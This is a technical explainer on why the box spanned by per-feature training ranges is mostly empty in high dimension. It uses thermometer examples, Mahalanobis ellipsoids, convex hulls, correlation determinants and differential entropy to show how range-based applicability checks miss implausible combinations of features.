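# Why the box spanned by per-feature training ranges is mostly empty in high dimension

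## What does a per-feature range check accept?

A range check is a simple way to judge whether a new input resembles a model's training data. It accepts the input if every feature lies between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the training data. For example, two thermometers half a metre apart on the same hot-water pipe might both range from about 20 °C to 80 °C over months of logging, without ever differing by more than a degree. If one then reads 25 °C and the other 75 °C, the check accepts the input because each reading is within its range, even though the 50-degree difference probably means that one thermometer has failed.

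### The accepted region is a box

A feature is one measured number describing an input, such as a sensor reading or the weight of a molecule. The training set is the collection of inputs from which someone built the model, and it forms a table with one row per input and one column per feature. Write $x_{ij}$ for the value of feature $j$ in row $i$. With $d$ features, the check needs a lower and an upper limit for each:

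$$\ell_j = \min_i x_{ij}, \qquad u_j = \max_i x_{ij}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, d.$$

It accepts a new input $x$ exactly when $\ell_j \le x_j \le u_j$ for every $j$. The accepted region is therefore a product of intervals,

$$[\ell_1, u_1] \times [\ell_2, u_2] \times \dots \times [\ell_d, u_d],$$

which is a rectangle for two features, an ordinary box for three and a hyperrectangle for more. Its usual name is the bounding box, here "the box" for short. Its volume is the product of its side lengths.

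Chemists have written about this region more than most, because they need to know which molecules a model can handle. The OECD adopted principles in 2004 that call for QSAR models, which predict a chemical's properties from its structure, to have a "defined domain of applicability". The box is the simplest candidate for that domain. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) noted that the range check cannot detect empty regions inside the box and does not account for correlation between features. These two drawbacks are closely connected, as a few readings will show.

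### Same ranges, same box

Here are five readings from the log, along with a third thermometer, C, on a different pipe.

| Reading | A (°C) | B, same pipe as A (°C) | C, another pipe (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 64 |
| 2 | 35 | 34 | 51 |
| 3 | 50 | 51 | 34 |
| 4 | 65 | 64 | 21 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Columns B and C hold the same five numbers in a different order, so they have the same marginal distribution, which is how one feature is distributed when the others are ignored. But B rises with A and C does not, so the two columns have different joint distributions with A. A joint distribution describes how features behave together, including which combinations of values occur.

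Correlation puts a number on this. For features $j$ and $k$ with means $\bar x_j$ and $\bar x_k$ it is

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)(x_{ik} - \bar x_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)^2 \, \sum_i (x_{ik} - \bar x_k)^2}},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only when the points lie exactly on a sloping straight line. A and B have a correlation of 0.999, A and C of 0.01. The correlation matrix $R$ is the table of all such pairs, with ones down the diagonal. Its determinant condenses the table into one number, equal to 1 when no features are correlated and near 0 when some feature is nearly a linear combination of the others. For two features the determinant is simply $1 - r^2$, or about 0.0016 for A and B and 0.9998 for A and C. (Correlation measures straight-line relations only. Points spread evenly around a circle have a correlation of zero, although either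 coordinate nearly fixes the other.)

The box is [20, 80] × [21, 80] both for A and B and for A and C. Each limit comes from a single column, and shuffling a column doesn't change its minimum or maximum, so all 120 ways to pair the five values of A with the five values of B give the same box. The box depends only on each feature's minimum and maximum, not on how the features are related.

### What counts as empty?

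How much of the box is empty depends on what counts as holding data, and the obvious definitions fail. If only the training points count, the whole box is empty, because a finite number of points has no volume. If every place with a probability density above zero counts, there may be no empty part. A normal distribution (a bell curve), for example, has a positive density everywhere. When one is fitted to the five pairs of A and B, its density at (25, 75) is roughly $10^{-595}$ of its peak, which is still above zero.

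Any useful statement therefore needs a rule that defines the supported region, the part of feature space that counts as holding data. Most people use one of four rules.

For bell-shaped data the natural choice is a high-density ellipsoid. Its boundary consists of points at an equal Mahalanobis distance from the mean. This distance takes the data's own spread as its unit in each direction, so a step across a narrow cloud of points counts for more than the same step along it. With mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the correlation matrix with each feature's spread multiplied back in), the region is

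$$\{x : (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu) \le c\}.$$

For a normal distribution with two features, $c = 9.21$ encloses 99% of the probability. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, note that when a density has one peak and elliptical symmetry, Mahalanobis distance and low density flag the same points. They flag different points when the data are skewed or have several peaks. If the pipe is usually either idle near 25 °C or running near 75 °C, the ellipsoid still covers temperatures around 50 °C, where hardly any readings fall.

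The smallest set holding nearly all the probability does not have this problem. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, write it as the solution of

$$\min \operatorname{vol}(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(x \in S) \ge \delta,$$

with $\delta$ at 0.9, say. The solution is a level set of the density: every point where the density is at least some threshold. The reason is easy to see. If the set left out a dense patch and kept a sparse one, swapping them would hold the same probability in less volume. Einmahl and Mason (1992) and Polonik (1997) introduced such sets, according to *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017). For a normal distribution the smallest set is the ellipsoid again, but in general it can be any shape and can come in separate pieces, one for the idle pipe and one for the running pipe. The price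 is that someone has to estimate the density. Gao and colleagues point out that without strong assumptions the number of samples this takes grows exponentially with the number of features.

Devroye and Wise proposed something cruder in 1980, which *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) describes as simple and natural: draw a small ball around every training point and take the union,

$$\hat S = \bigcup_{i=1}^n \mathcal{B}(x_i, \varepsilon).$$

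*Estimation of surface area* (2020) uses a version in which the radius $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. This fixed-radius neighbourhood assumes very little about the shape of the data, but the answer depends on $\varepsilon$. The features also need rescaling first, because the same radius applies to every feature, and a ball of radius 5 means little when one axis is in degrees and another in bars of pressure.

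The last rule uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. It consists of every weighted average $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ of those points whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Like the ellipsoid, it has no holes, so it covers the gap between idle and running.

The convex hull of the training set can also leave out normal data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 features a new sample almost never falls inside the hull. For points spread uniformly through a ball, the training set would need more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points for its hull to have much chance of containing a new one, which at $d = 100$ is around 11 trillion. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation,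 extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test samples do lie inside the hull when the features are the activities in a typical network's last hidden layer. He also found that nearness to the training data predicted accuracy better than whether a sample was inside the hull. Whether a sample counts as inside can therefore depend on the choice of features as well as on the rule.

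The rules all reject the pair (25, 75), which lies far outside the ellipsoid and the hull and is 35 °C from the nearest of the five training pairs. They disagree on (42, 42), an ordinary reading for this pipe. The ellipsoid and the hull include it, but balls of radius 5 °C around the training pairs do not, because the nearest pair is more than 10 °C away.

### Filled share and empty share

Once a rule has fixed a supported region $S$, the filled share is the fraction of the box's volume inside it, and the empty share is the rest:

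$$\text{filled share} = \frac{\operatorname{vol}(S \cap \text{box})}{\operatorname{vol}(\text{box})}, \qquad \text{empty share} = 1 - \text{filled share}.$$

The intersection is needed because an ellipsoid or a ball can extend past the box. The filled share is the probability that a point drawn uniformly from the box lands in the supported region. It is a fraction of volume, not of data. Every training point is inside the box by construction, even if 99.9% of the box is empty.

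The five readings are too few for a serious estimate, but they show how much the filled share can vary. Under the hull rule, A and B fill 2.3% of their box, and A and C fill 47% of the same box. With balls of radius 5 °C instead of the hull, A and B fill 7.8%, and with a radius of 2 °C they fill 1.2%. A claim that a box is "98% empty" therefore means little without knowing the rule and its settings.

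The scale of the features can also matter. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit stretches the box and the hull by the same factor, so the hull still fills the same share of the box. Taking the logarithm of a feature can change that share because it stretches some parts of the box more than others.

### Why people use range checks anyway

For fifty features, the box requires only 100 stored numbers and at most 100 comparisons per input, whereas the correlation matrix has 1,225 distinct entries off the diagonal. The box is also easy to read. *New public QSAR model for carcinogenicity* presents the domain of one of its models as a table of eight features, each with a minimum and a maximum, so a reader can check a molecule against it by hand. A failed range check also shows which feature is out of range, so an operator knows which sensor to look at, whereas a large Mahalanobis distance alone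 doesn't identify the feature responsible.

Range checks are still used. Alker, Tsiros and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, used a box to check inputs to a model of how strongly certain persistent fluorinated chemicals activate a receptor in human cells. Each chemical also had to stay within a limit on leverage, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in directions where those data vary little. About 10% of more than 10,000 chemicals passed both tests.

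The R package recipes, which prepares data for models, includes a function named check_range. RDocumentation's *recipes (version 1.4.0)* (2026) still lists it in the release of August 2026. The function records each column's minimum and maximum in the training set. According to tidymodels' *check_range* documentation, it then by default extends the allowed range by 5% of the training range at each end, so a column that ran from 0 to 100 in training may run from −5 to 105 afterwards. This makes every side of the box 10% longer, so the accepted volume is 2.6 times that of the training box with 10 features and 117 times with 50.

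The source code, *R/range_check.R*, checks the columns one at a time. For each column, it compares the smallest and largest new values with the two limits. If a value is out of bounds, the message gives the column, the value and the limit it crossed, but not the row. By default, the function stops with an error at the first column that fails, but a user can choose to get a warning for each failing column instead. The pair (25, 75) would pass because the code never checks two columns together.

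Scikit-fingerprints, a Python library for machine learning on molecules, offers the box as one of 11 methods for deciding whether a molecule falls within a model's domain (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, *Scikit-fingerprints*, 2026). According to the library's documentation, the box check (*BoundingBoxADChecker*) "scales very well" with both samples and features. The convex hull check (*ConvexHullADChecker*) is documented as realistic for at most 1,000 to 3,000 molecules, and as marking every molecule as outside when there are more than roughly ten features.

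By default, the box checker rejects a molecule if any feature falls outside its training range. Users can tighten the check by replacing the extremes with percentiles, such as the 1st and 99th, or loosen it by letting a molecule break a set number of ranges. With either setting, the checker still ignores how features combine. The documentation's example has three training rows, (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.9, 0.8), in which all three features rise together. The checker correctly rejects (0.0, 0.9, 1.0), whose first and third values are out of range. It would accept (0.1, 0.9, 0.3), where the second feature is at its highest while the other two are at their lowest.

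## How much of the box is empty when sensors are correlated?

For bell-shaped data, the number of features and their correlations determine how much of the box is empty. An example with two thermometers shows how.

Suppose two temperature sensors sit on a pipe that runs all day, and each reads 60 °C on average with a standard deviation of 5 °C. In training, each sensor's readings ranged from 45 to 75 °C, three standard deviations either side of the mean. Several hundred independent readings would give about that range, and a longer log would tend to widen it. The box is a square 30 °C on a side, whatever the correlation $\rho$ between the sensors.

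### Two thermometers

We define the supported region as the ellipse that touches all four sides of the square. It contains every pair of readings whose squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is at most $3^2 = 9$. For a normal distribution, it contains 98.9% of pairs at any correlation.

Its area is easiest to find in standard deviations. Write $z_A = (x_A - 60)/5$ for thermometer A and likewise $z_B$ for B, so that the square runs from −3 to 3 on each axis. The squared distance is then

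$$D^2 = \frac{z_A^2 - 2\rho z_A z_B + z_B^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{(z_A+z_B)^2}{2(1+\rho)} + \frac{(z_A-z_B)^2}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With no correlation this is just $z_A^2 + z_B^2$, and the ellipse is a circle of radius 3 in a square of side 6. Correlation stretches the circle along the diagonal on which the two readings agree and squeezes it along the other. The half-lengths become $3\sqrt{1+\rho}$ and $3\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so the area is $9\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Dividing by the square's area of 36 gives

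$$\text{filled share} = \frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The ellipse fills 79% of the square at $\rho = 0$, 34% at 0.9 and 11% at 0.99, and it touches all four sides at every correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$ it is 41 °C long and 9.5 °C wide, and the square's diagonal is 42 °C.

At $\rho = 0.9$, a new input in which both thermometers read 70 °C has a $D^2$ of 4.2, while one in which A reads 70 °C and B reads 50 °C has a $D^2$ of 80. Both inputs pass the range check, because every reading is two standard deviations from the mean.

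The gap arises because the sum of the readings normally varies much more than their difference. The sum has a standard deviation of 9.7 °C, so two readings that are each 10 degrees high put it only about two standard deviations above its mean. The difference has a standard deviation of 2.2 °C, so a difference of 20 degrees is nearly nine standard deviations. For a normal distribution, the density at (70, 50) is about $3.5 \times 10^{-17}$ of the density at (70, 70). If the thermometers were uncorrelated, both inputs would have a $D^2$ of 8 and would count as ordinary.

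### Any number of sensors

The same argument works for $d$ features. Measure each in standard deviations from its mean, and suppose that every range extends $k$ standard deviations either way. The box is then a cube of side $2k$ centred on the mean. The supported region is the ellipsoid

$$\{z : z^\top R^{-1} z \le k^2\},$$

where $R$ is the correlation matrix. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value that $z_j$ takes in this region is $k\sqrt{R_{jj}}$. The diagonal entries of $R$ are all 1, so the ellipsoid reaches exactly to each face of the cube.

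For its volume, start with a ball of radius $k$. The matrix $R^{1/2}$ turns that ball into the ellipsoid, and in doing so multiplies its volume by $\sqrt{\det R}$. The ball's own volume is $\pi^{d/2} k^d / \Gamma(d/2+1)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions ($\Gamma(m+1) = m!$ for whole numbers). Divide by the cube's volume, $(2k)^d$, and $k$ cancels:

$$\text{filled share} = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2+1)} \cdot \sqrt{\det R}.$$

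The fraction in front is the share of a cube that a ball fills when it touches every face, and it depends only on the number of features. The correlations enter only through $\sqrt{\det R}$. For two features, the factors are $\pi/4$ and $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, as before.

### A ball in a cube

The ball fills 0.785 of the cube in two dimensions, 0.524 in three, 0.0025 in ten and $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ in twenty. The rest of the cube's volume is in its corners. The middle of each face is $k$ from the centre, but each corner is $k\sqrt{d}$ away. In twenty dimensions that is 4.5 times as far, and the cube has more than a million corners.

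A point is in the ball only if its squared coordinates add up to $k^2$ or less. For a point drawn uniformly from the cube, each squared coordinate averages $k^2/3$, so their sum averages $dk^2/3$. With three features that average equals the limit, and with twenty it is 6.7 times the limit, so a typical point is far outside the ball. The ball's share of the cube's volume also falls faster as features are added. Going from 8 features to 10 leaves 16% of the previous share, and going from 18 to 20 leaves 8%.

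Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used this ratio to criticise a common way of testing models. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input to a model affects its output. In the most popular method, the analyst sets every input to a central value, then moves one at a time to its minimum and maximum, returning it to the centre before moving the next. The tested points therefore lie on a cross through the centre of the box. None is more than half a side from the centre, so the whole cross fits inside the ball. According to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), which repeats the argument, the method leaves over 99.75% of the space unexplored when there are ten inputs.

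*The Beginning and the End* (2013), a work on cosmology and the meaning of life, cites their ratio of ball to cube volume in twelve dimensions, 0.000326, to criticize fine-tuning arguments. People making these arguments consider whether a universe with different physical constants could support life, typically changing one of 31 constants at a time. In 31 dimensions, the ball fills about $4.6 \times 10^{-15}$ of the cube.

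Even the ball's share of the cube overstates how much the method covers, because the cross takes up only a small part of the ball. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (Zonta, Jovanovic Buha et al., 2025), a study of a lithium-ion battery model, calls the ten-dimensional figure of 0.0025 a "very generous upper bound". The convex hull of the cross is a tighter region that fills $1/d!$ of the cube, which is a sixth with three inputs and $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ with ten.

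Leaving volume unexplored can do a lot of harm unless the model is linear, in which case the effects of separate changes add up and the cross is enough to predict the corners. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), Saltelli's explanation of the problem for general readers, gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at particular combinations of inputs. Moving one input at a time from the centre would never find them. People still do this. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, searched 16,513 documents and found that global methods, which vary the inputs together, made up roughly a fifth of the literature.

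An analyst with a computer model can reduce the empty space by running the model at better-spread points, since a simulation accepts any combination of inputs. Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, keep the one-at-a-time comparisons but place many sets of them around the box to leave few gaps. Someone with a log of pipe temperatures can't do this, because the log won't contain (70, 50), however long it runs, unless a thermometer fails.

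### What correlation takes away

Saltelli and Annoni's ratio applies to inputs that can vary freely. When sensors move together, the factor $\sqrt{\det R}$ always shrinks the filled share further. This follows from Hadamard's 1893 inequality, which bounds determinants.

We can represent each feature as an arrow of length 1, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to their correlation. Then $\sqrt{\det R}$ is the volume of the slanted box that has these arrows as its edges. Hadamard's inequality bounds this volume by the product of the edge lengths, which is 1. The volume equals 1 only when all the arrows are at right angles, meaning that no features are correlated. At $\rho = 0.9$, two arrows are 26° apart and the parallelogram between them has an area of 0.44. A correlation of −0.9 gives the same area and leaves just as much of the box empty, but the ellipse lies along the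 other diagonal.

The volume of the slanted box can be built up one arrow at a time, which gives a more practical reading of the determinant. Let $q_j$ be the share of feature $j$'s variance left over after the best linear prediction from features 1 to $j-1$, with $q_1 = 1$. Then

$$\det R = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_d.$$

A sensor that the earlier ones don't predict at all has $q_j = 1$ and doesn't change the determinant. If they predict it almost perfectly, $q_j$ is near 0, which is enough by itself to make the ellipsoid nearly flat.

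How fast the determinant falls as sensors are added depends on the pattern of correlations. Two patterns have simple formulas.

In a well-stirred tank, every thermometer follows the same water temperature and adds some error of its own, so all pairs might have the same correlation $\rho$. The same matrix appears in finance. *Statistical moments, risk weighting and percentiles of a loss distribution* (2026), a paper on credit portfolios, works out its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the ellipsoid's axes. One eigenvalue is $1+(d-1)\rho$, for the direction in which all the features rise together. The other $d-1$ are all $1-\rho$, for directions in which the features move apart. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues:

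$$\det R = (1-\rho)^{d-1}\,\bigl(1+(d-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With ten thermometers like the two on the pipe and $\rho = 0.9$, the ellipsoid extends 45 °C from the centre in the direction where all ten agree, almost to the corner of the box at 47 °C. In each of the other nine directions it extends only 4.7 °C. As $\rho$ approaches 1, every entry of $R$ approaches 1 and the ellipsoid collapses onto a line, the limiting case in *The Double-Constant Matrix, Centering Matrix and Equicorrelation Matrix* (2021). *Likelihood Geometry of Correlation Models* (2020) gives the condition $\rho > -1/(d-1)$, so twenty sensors can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another.

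This pattern also has a simple formula for squared distance, which *Dynamic Factor Correlation Model* (2025) uses in a proof:

$$D^2 = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\left(\sum_j z_j^2 - \frac{\rho\,\bigl(\sum_j z_j\bigr)^2}{1+(d-1)\rho}\right).$$

$D^2$ is 4.4 when all ten thermometers in the tank read 70 °C, and 147 when one of them reads 50 °C instead. For ten features, 99% of readings have a $D^2$ below 23.2. The differing reading raises $D^2$ more than it did in the pair, where $D^2$ was 80, because a thermometer's reading can be predicted more accurately from nine others than from one.

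The other pattern suits thermometers spaced along a long pipe, where correlation fades with distance. Neighbours have correlation $\rho$, sensors two apart have $\rho^2$, and so on. Once the nearest earlier sensor is known, those further back add nothing to the prediction, so every $q_j$ after the first is $1-\rho^2$ and

$$\det R = (1-\rho^2)^{d-1}.$$

The table gives the filled share for the touching ellipsoid, with no correlation and with both patterns at $\rho = 0.9$.

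| Sensors | No correlation | All pairs at 0.9 | Chain, neighbours at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.0035 | 0.0059 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 20 | $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-17}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-15}$ |

With twenty sensors in the tank, a program drawing a billion random points from the box per second would take almost a year, on average, to hit the ellipsoid once.

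The chain is nearly as empty as the tank, even though its first and twentieth sensors have a correlation of only 0.14. The filled share depends on how well each new sensor can be predicted from the earlier ones, and a single close neighbour provides most of that predictive power. In the chain, the earlier sensors leave 19% of each new sensor's variance unexplained. In the tank, the unexplained share starts at 19% for the second sensor and falls towards 10% as more are added, so by the twentieth sensor the tank's filled share is about 100 times smaller than the chain's. Weaker correlation has a smaller effect. With ten sensors and every pair correlated at 0.5, the ellipsoid fills 0.00026 of the box, about a tenth of the uncorrelated figure.

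### How large should the ellipsoid be?

The table's larger rows are misleading because they count the part of the box outside the ellipsoid as empty, even though many readings fall there. The ellipsoid that touches the box holds 98.9% of the readings from two thermometers, but only 47% from ten and 1.7% from twenty, whatever their correlation. With twenty uncorrelated thermometers, about 95% of ordinary readings fall inside the box, and nearly all of those are outside the ellipsoid.

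A fairer estimate uses an ellipsoid large enough to hold 99% of the readings. With ten or twenty features, the ellipsoid extends past the faces of the box, so the ratio of its volume to the box's is only an upper limit on the share of the box it fills. For twenty uncorrelated sensors that limit is 4%, so the box is still mostly empty, but the limit is more than a million times the ball-in-cube ratio in the table.

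When every pair of sensors has a correlation of 0.9, the 99% ellipsoid fills at most $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ of the box for ten sensors and $5.3 \times 10^{-11}$ for twenty. Enlarging the ellipsoid multiplies its volume by the same factor at every correlation, so its volume is still $\sqrt{\det R}$ times what it would be if the sensors were uncorrelated. For twenty sensors in the tank, correlation alone shrinks the volume by a factor of about 700 million. These figures assume bell-shaped data. Data along a curve can leave a box almost empty even when $\det R$ is 1.

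## Does the empty share always grow exponentially?

No, an added feature can shrink the filled share by a steady factor, by a larger factor each time, or not at all, depending on the data. Differential entropy gives a more general account than the ellipsoid formula because it measures how widely a distribution of any shape spreads its probability.

### Entropy as a volume

Claude Shannon introduced differential entropy in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). For data with density $f$ it is

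$$h(X) = -\int f(x)\,\ln f(x)\,dx,$$

which is the average of $-\ln f(X)$ over points drawn from the distribution.

A feature spread evenly over an interval of length $L$ has density $1/L$, so its entropy $h$ is $\ln L$ and $e^h$ is $L$. For any other distribution, $e^h$ is an effective width. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an effective width of $\sqrt{2\pi e}\,\sigma$, or about $4.13\sigma$. For the thermometers with a standard deviation of 5 °C, that is 20.7 °C.

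With many features, $e^h$ becomes an effective volume. Let $V_d(q)$ be the volume of the smallest set that holds probability $q$. Shannon showed that, under certain conditions,

$$\frac{\ln V_d(q)}{d} \to H \quad \text{as } d \to \infty,$$

where $H$ is the limit of the entropy per feature, $h/d$. The limit is the same for every $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the smallest set holding half the data and the smallest holding 99% grow at the same rate per feature.

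With many features, $-\ln f(X)$ is often a sum of many small contributions, so its value at nearly every data point is close to its average, $h$. The density is then about $e^{-h}$ almost everywhere the data fall. A region with that density and a total probability near 1 must have a volume of about $e^h$.

The volume is only roughly $e^h$. For independent features with the same distribution, the bounds that Trîmbiţaş (2012) proves in *Differential Entropy* allow it to differ from $e^h$ by a factor of up to roughly $e^{d\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small if $d$ is large enough. For 20 uncorrelated normal features, the smallest set holding 99% of the data is 68 times as large as $e^h$, a factor of 1.24 per feature. For 1,000 features, the factor per feature is 1.05. Entropy therefore gives the rate of decay more reliably than the exact share at a given $d$.

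### When the rule holds

Shannon's result applies to ergodic processes, roughly signals whose long-run averages match their probabilities. Twenty different sensors on a machine need not behave like twenty successive samples of one signal. Bobkov and Madiman (2011), in *Concentration of the information in data with log-concave distributions*, replaced ergodicity with the condition that the logarithm of the density is concave. Under this condition, $-\ln f(X)$ rarely differs from $h$ by more than a multiple of $\sqrt d$, which is small compared with $d$. In *An equipartition property for high-dimensional log-concave distributions* (2012), they note that this class includes every normal distribution and the uniform distribution on any bounded convex region. *Concentration of information content for convex measures* (2015) links entropy to volume for a broader class.

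The rule can fail for a plant with two very different states. Suppose a plant has 20 sensors and is idle half the time. While it is idle, each sensor varies uniformly and independently over an interval of 1 °C. While it is running, each varies in the same way over a separate interval of 10 °C. Then $e^h$ is $2 \times 10^{10}$, but any set holding 99% of the readings has to include nearly all of the running region, whose volume is $10^{20}$. The rule fails here because entropy averages the logarithms of the two volumes, while the smallest set has to cover both regions. Applying the rule to each state separately gives the right answer.

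### Where the volume goes

Dividing $e^h$ by the volume of the box gives an estimate of the filled share. Write $L_j = u_j - \ell_j$ for the training range of feature $j$. Adding and subtracting the features' separate entropies splits the logarithm into two losses:

$$\ln(\text{filled share}) \approx -\underbrace{\sum_j \bigl[\ln L_j - h(X_j)\bigr]}_{\text{shape loss}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Bigl[\sum_j h(X_j) - h(X)\Bigr]}_{\text{total correlation}}.$$

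The shape loss measures how much narrower each feature's effective width is than its range. It is zero for a feature spread evenly over its range, because a uniform distribution has the highest entropy within an interval. Thermometer readings with an effective width of 20.7 °C and a range of 30 °C have a shape loss of 0.37, which multiplies the filled share by 0.69.

Total correlation measures how much the features depend on one another. It is never negative, because joint entropy never exceeds the sum of the separate entropies, and it is zero only when the features are independent. Unlike $\det R$, it detects any form of dependence, including that between the uncorrelated coordinates of points in a thin ring. Taking the logarithm of a feature leaves total correlation unchanged and can change only the shape loss.

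For normal data, total correlation has a simple formula. Measure each feature in standard deviations. Each separate entropy is then $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e)$, and the joint entropy is $\tfrac12\ln\bigl[(2\pi e)^d \det R\bigr]$. As *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) derives, subtracting the joint entropy from the sum leaves

$$\text{total correlation} = -\tfrac12 \ln \det R.$$

Total correlation therefore multiplies the filled share by $\sqrt{\det R}$, the same factor as in the ellipsoid formula. Two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9 have a total correlation of 0.83, which again gives a factor of $e^{-0.83} \approx 0.44$. Statisticians also use $\det R$ to test whether normal features are mutually independent. According to *Sharp Berry-Esseen Bounds for the Log Determinant of a Gaussian Sample Correlation* (2026), the likelihood ratio statistic for this test is a multiple of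 $-\ln\det R$, with $R$ estimated from the sample.

### How fast the losses add up

The filled share shrinks exponentially when the total loss grows in proportion to $d$. If the average loss per feature settles at some $c > 0$, the filled share is roughly $e^{-cd}$. This happens in the well-stirred tank. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of thermometers, each new one eventually adds $-\tfrac12\ln(0.1) = 1.15$ to the total correlation, and every thermometer has the same shape loss.

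Packing more sensors into the same space makes the filled share shrink faster than exponentially. In the chain of thermometers along a pipe, with neighbours correlated at 0.9, doubling the number of sensors on the same length of pipe raises the correlation between neighbours to $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95. Correlation then multiplies the filled share by 0.32 per sensor instead of 0.44, and doubling the number again lowers the factor to 0.23. The factor keeps falling because each sensor becomes easier to predict from its neighbours.

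The filled share decays more slowly if the losses shrink from one feature to the next. For example, if the loss from the $j$-th feature is $1/j$, the losses add up to about $\ln d$, and the filled share falls only in proportion to $1/d$.

The filled share of the box stops shrinking when the added features are independent of the rest and uniform over their ranges. Suppose a log contains readings from ten correlated thermometers, and an engineer adds ten dial settings, each picked uniformly at random. The box gains ten dimensions, but the filled share does not change.

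### With 10,000 training rows

For normal data, the shape loss depends on how far the training ranges reach. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the largest of $n$ normal values. On average it lies about

$$(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$$

standard deviations above the mean. For 10,000 rows the formula gives 3.86, and the exact figure is 3.85. The range is therefore about 7.7 standard deviations, compared with an effective width of 4.13, and each added independent feature multiplies the filled share by about 0.54. When all pairs have a correlation of 0.9, total correlation contributes another factor of about 0.32, which brings the product to 0.17.

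The table compares five kinds of data. The exponential distribution describes, for example, waiting times for events that happen at random at a constant rate. The factor per feature is the value that applies when there are many features.

| Features, with 10,000 rows | Factor per added feature | Estimated filled share, 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 1 | 1 |
| Independent, normal | 0.54 | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
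| Independent, exponential | 0.28 | $7 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Normal chain, neighbours at 0.9 | 0.23 | $5 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Normal, all pairs at 0.9 | 0.17 | $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |

When the features are independent waiting times, the box is almost as empty as it is for the chain of thermometers. A few very long waits stretch each feature's range to nearly ten times the mean, while the effective width is only 2.7 times the mean.

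More training data makes the box emptier because rare extremes widen the ranges while the distribution and its $e^h$ stay the same. For independent normal features, the factor per feature is 0.64 with 1,000 rows and 0.42 with a million.

The filled share given by the touching-ellipsoid formula falls faster than these rates. With no correlation, the 20th feature multiplies the share by 0.28 and the 100th by 0.13. The share falls this fast because the formula makes the box grow with the ellipsoid. For normal data the squared distance $D^2$ averages $d$, so an ellipsoid holding about half the data, and the box that touches it, must reach about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 4.5 with 20 features and 10 with 100.

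Adding features doesn't widen the training box's existing ranges, because each range depends only on its own column and the number of rows. With 100 features, the box still extends about 3.85 standard deviations each way.

### Data that fill the box

Suppose an engineer trains a controller on a simulated cart. For each run, the simulator independently draws the cart's mass, wheel friction, motor delay and 27 other parameters, each uniformly from its own interval. The joint density is constant over the whole 30-dimensional box of allowed values. Each parameter's entropy is the logarithm of its interval's length, so the shape loss is zero, and independence makes the total correlation zero. *Intrinsic entropies of log-concave distributions* (2017) describes the same example using typical sets, the regions where the density is close to $e^{-h}$ or above. For independent features that are uniform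 on $[0, A]$, the typical set is the entire cube.

With 10,000 runs, each training range covers on average 99.98% of its interval. The box spanned by these ranges lies just inside the box of allowed values, so data can fall anywhere in it. Its filled share is 1 whether there are 30 parameters or 3,000.

A full factorial experiment does the same for a fixed set of levels, for example by testing all 64 combinations of four temperatures, four pressures and four catalysts. In both cases the box is full because a person chose to vary the features separately. This applies only to features the person controls. The cart's position, speed and motor current during a run depend on the parameters and on one another, so a box built from those measurements could be mostly empty.

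### Impossible or only unsampled?

A full box can still contain many regions with no training data. Halving each of the cart's 30 parameter ranges divides the box into $2^{30}$ cells, or about a billion, and a million runs can reach at most 0.1% of them. The simulator's next run could still land in any of the others. On the pipe, by contrast, the combination of 70 °C and 50 °C is missing because the water makes both thermometers rise together.

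Whether these gaps count as part of the supported region depends on the rule used to define it. A level set of the true density includes all of the cart's box. A million balls around the training points, with a radius of a tenth of each range, fill at most $2 \times 10^{-29}$ of the box, so a rule based on them leaves out almost all of it.

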